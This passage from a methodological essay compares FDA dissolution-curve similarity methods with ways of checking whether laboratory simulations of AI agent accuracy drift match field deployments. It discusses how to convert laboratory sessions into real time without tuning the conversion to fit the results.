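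The FDA's other option avoids that difficulty. The company fits each curve with a model of no more than three parameters and bases the similarity region on how much those parameters vary among approved batches. Of these methods, this is the closest to a variation-based margin for drift curves, where deployments would replace batches and the parameters would be a starting level and a slope. The guidance doesn't specify how many batches the company needs for this step.

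| Method | Reference curves | Source of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fogarty and Small | A population of people, each with their own curve | Expert judgement |
| Dette and colleagues | One | Fixed in advance |
| FDA similarity factor | One average curve | Fixed at about 10 points |
| FDA limits from reference batches | A population of batches | Differences between batches |

### Converting laboratory time to real time

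Every comparison above assumes that the experimenter knows which moment in the laboratory corresponds to week 6. Suppose users at the eight firms average five sessions a week with their agents, so 60 laboratory sessions represent 12 weeks. The laboratory agent's accuracy falls in a straight line by 3.5 points over those 60 sessions, half the average fall in the field.

An experimenter who has seen both curves might change the conversion to ten sessions a week. The 60 sessions then cover only six weeks, and the laboratory slope becomes 0.58 points a week, which matches the field average exactly. If both curves are straight lines, some conversion from sessions to weeks will make any laboratory decline match the field average. Only a laboratory result showing no drift or an improvement could still fail.

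Curved drift can make it easier to tell a wrong clock from a wrong amount of drift, but often not by much. If drift grows with the square root of time, doubling the speed of the clock has the same effect as multiplying all the drift by 1.41, so the two errors can't be told apart. They are easier to distinguish when the curve levels off, because stretching time doesn't change the final level, but the experiment has to run long enough to reach that level. Fitting a separate time conversion to each firm's drift would make the problem worse, since it could absorb the differences between firms that a paired design is supposed to test.

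The experimenter should therefore fix the conversion before comparing any curves, preferably by counting something that plausibly causes drift. For an agent that forgets because its memory fills up, the experimenter might count the text it processes each week. If one firm's agent processes three times as much text as another's, each can have its own conversion, as long as the amounts come from usage records and not from the drift results. Some firms' agents may drift faster only because people use them more, so separate conversions might also reduce τ.

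A compressed run may need to track both usage and calendar time. An agent's memory fills up with use, but a firm's prices, files and software change with the calendar, so a run that packs 12 weeks of conversations into a day has to include those changes at the right points.

If the conversion based on usage records is uncertain by 20% either way, a laboratory agent's apparent fall of 7 points in 12 weeks might correspond to a fall of 5.6 to 8.4 points. The experimenter can report the result at both extremes and require it to pass at each.

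Adjusting a laboratory test to fit real data is legitimate while the test is still being developed. The FDA lets companies change the conditions of a dissolution test until its results correspond to those in people, using at least three batches that differ both in the test and in people. To validate the test, the agency suggests making two batches with different dissolution curves and checking whether they also behave differently in people. A drift experimenter could similarly estimate the conversion from deployments set aside for development.
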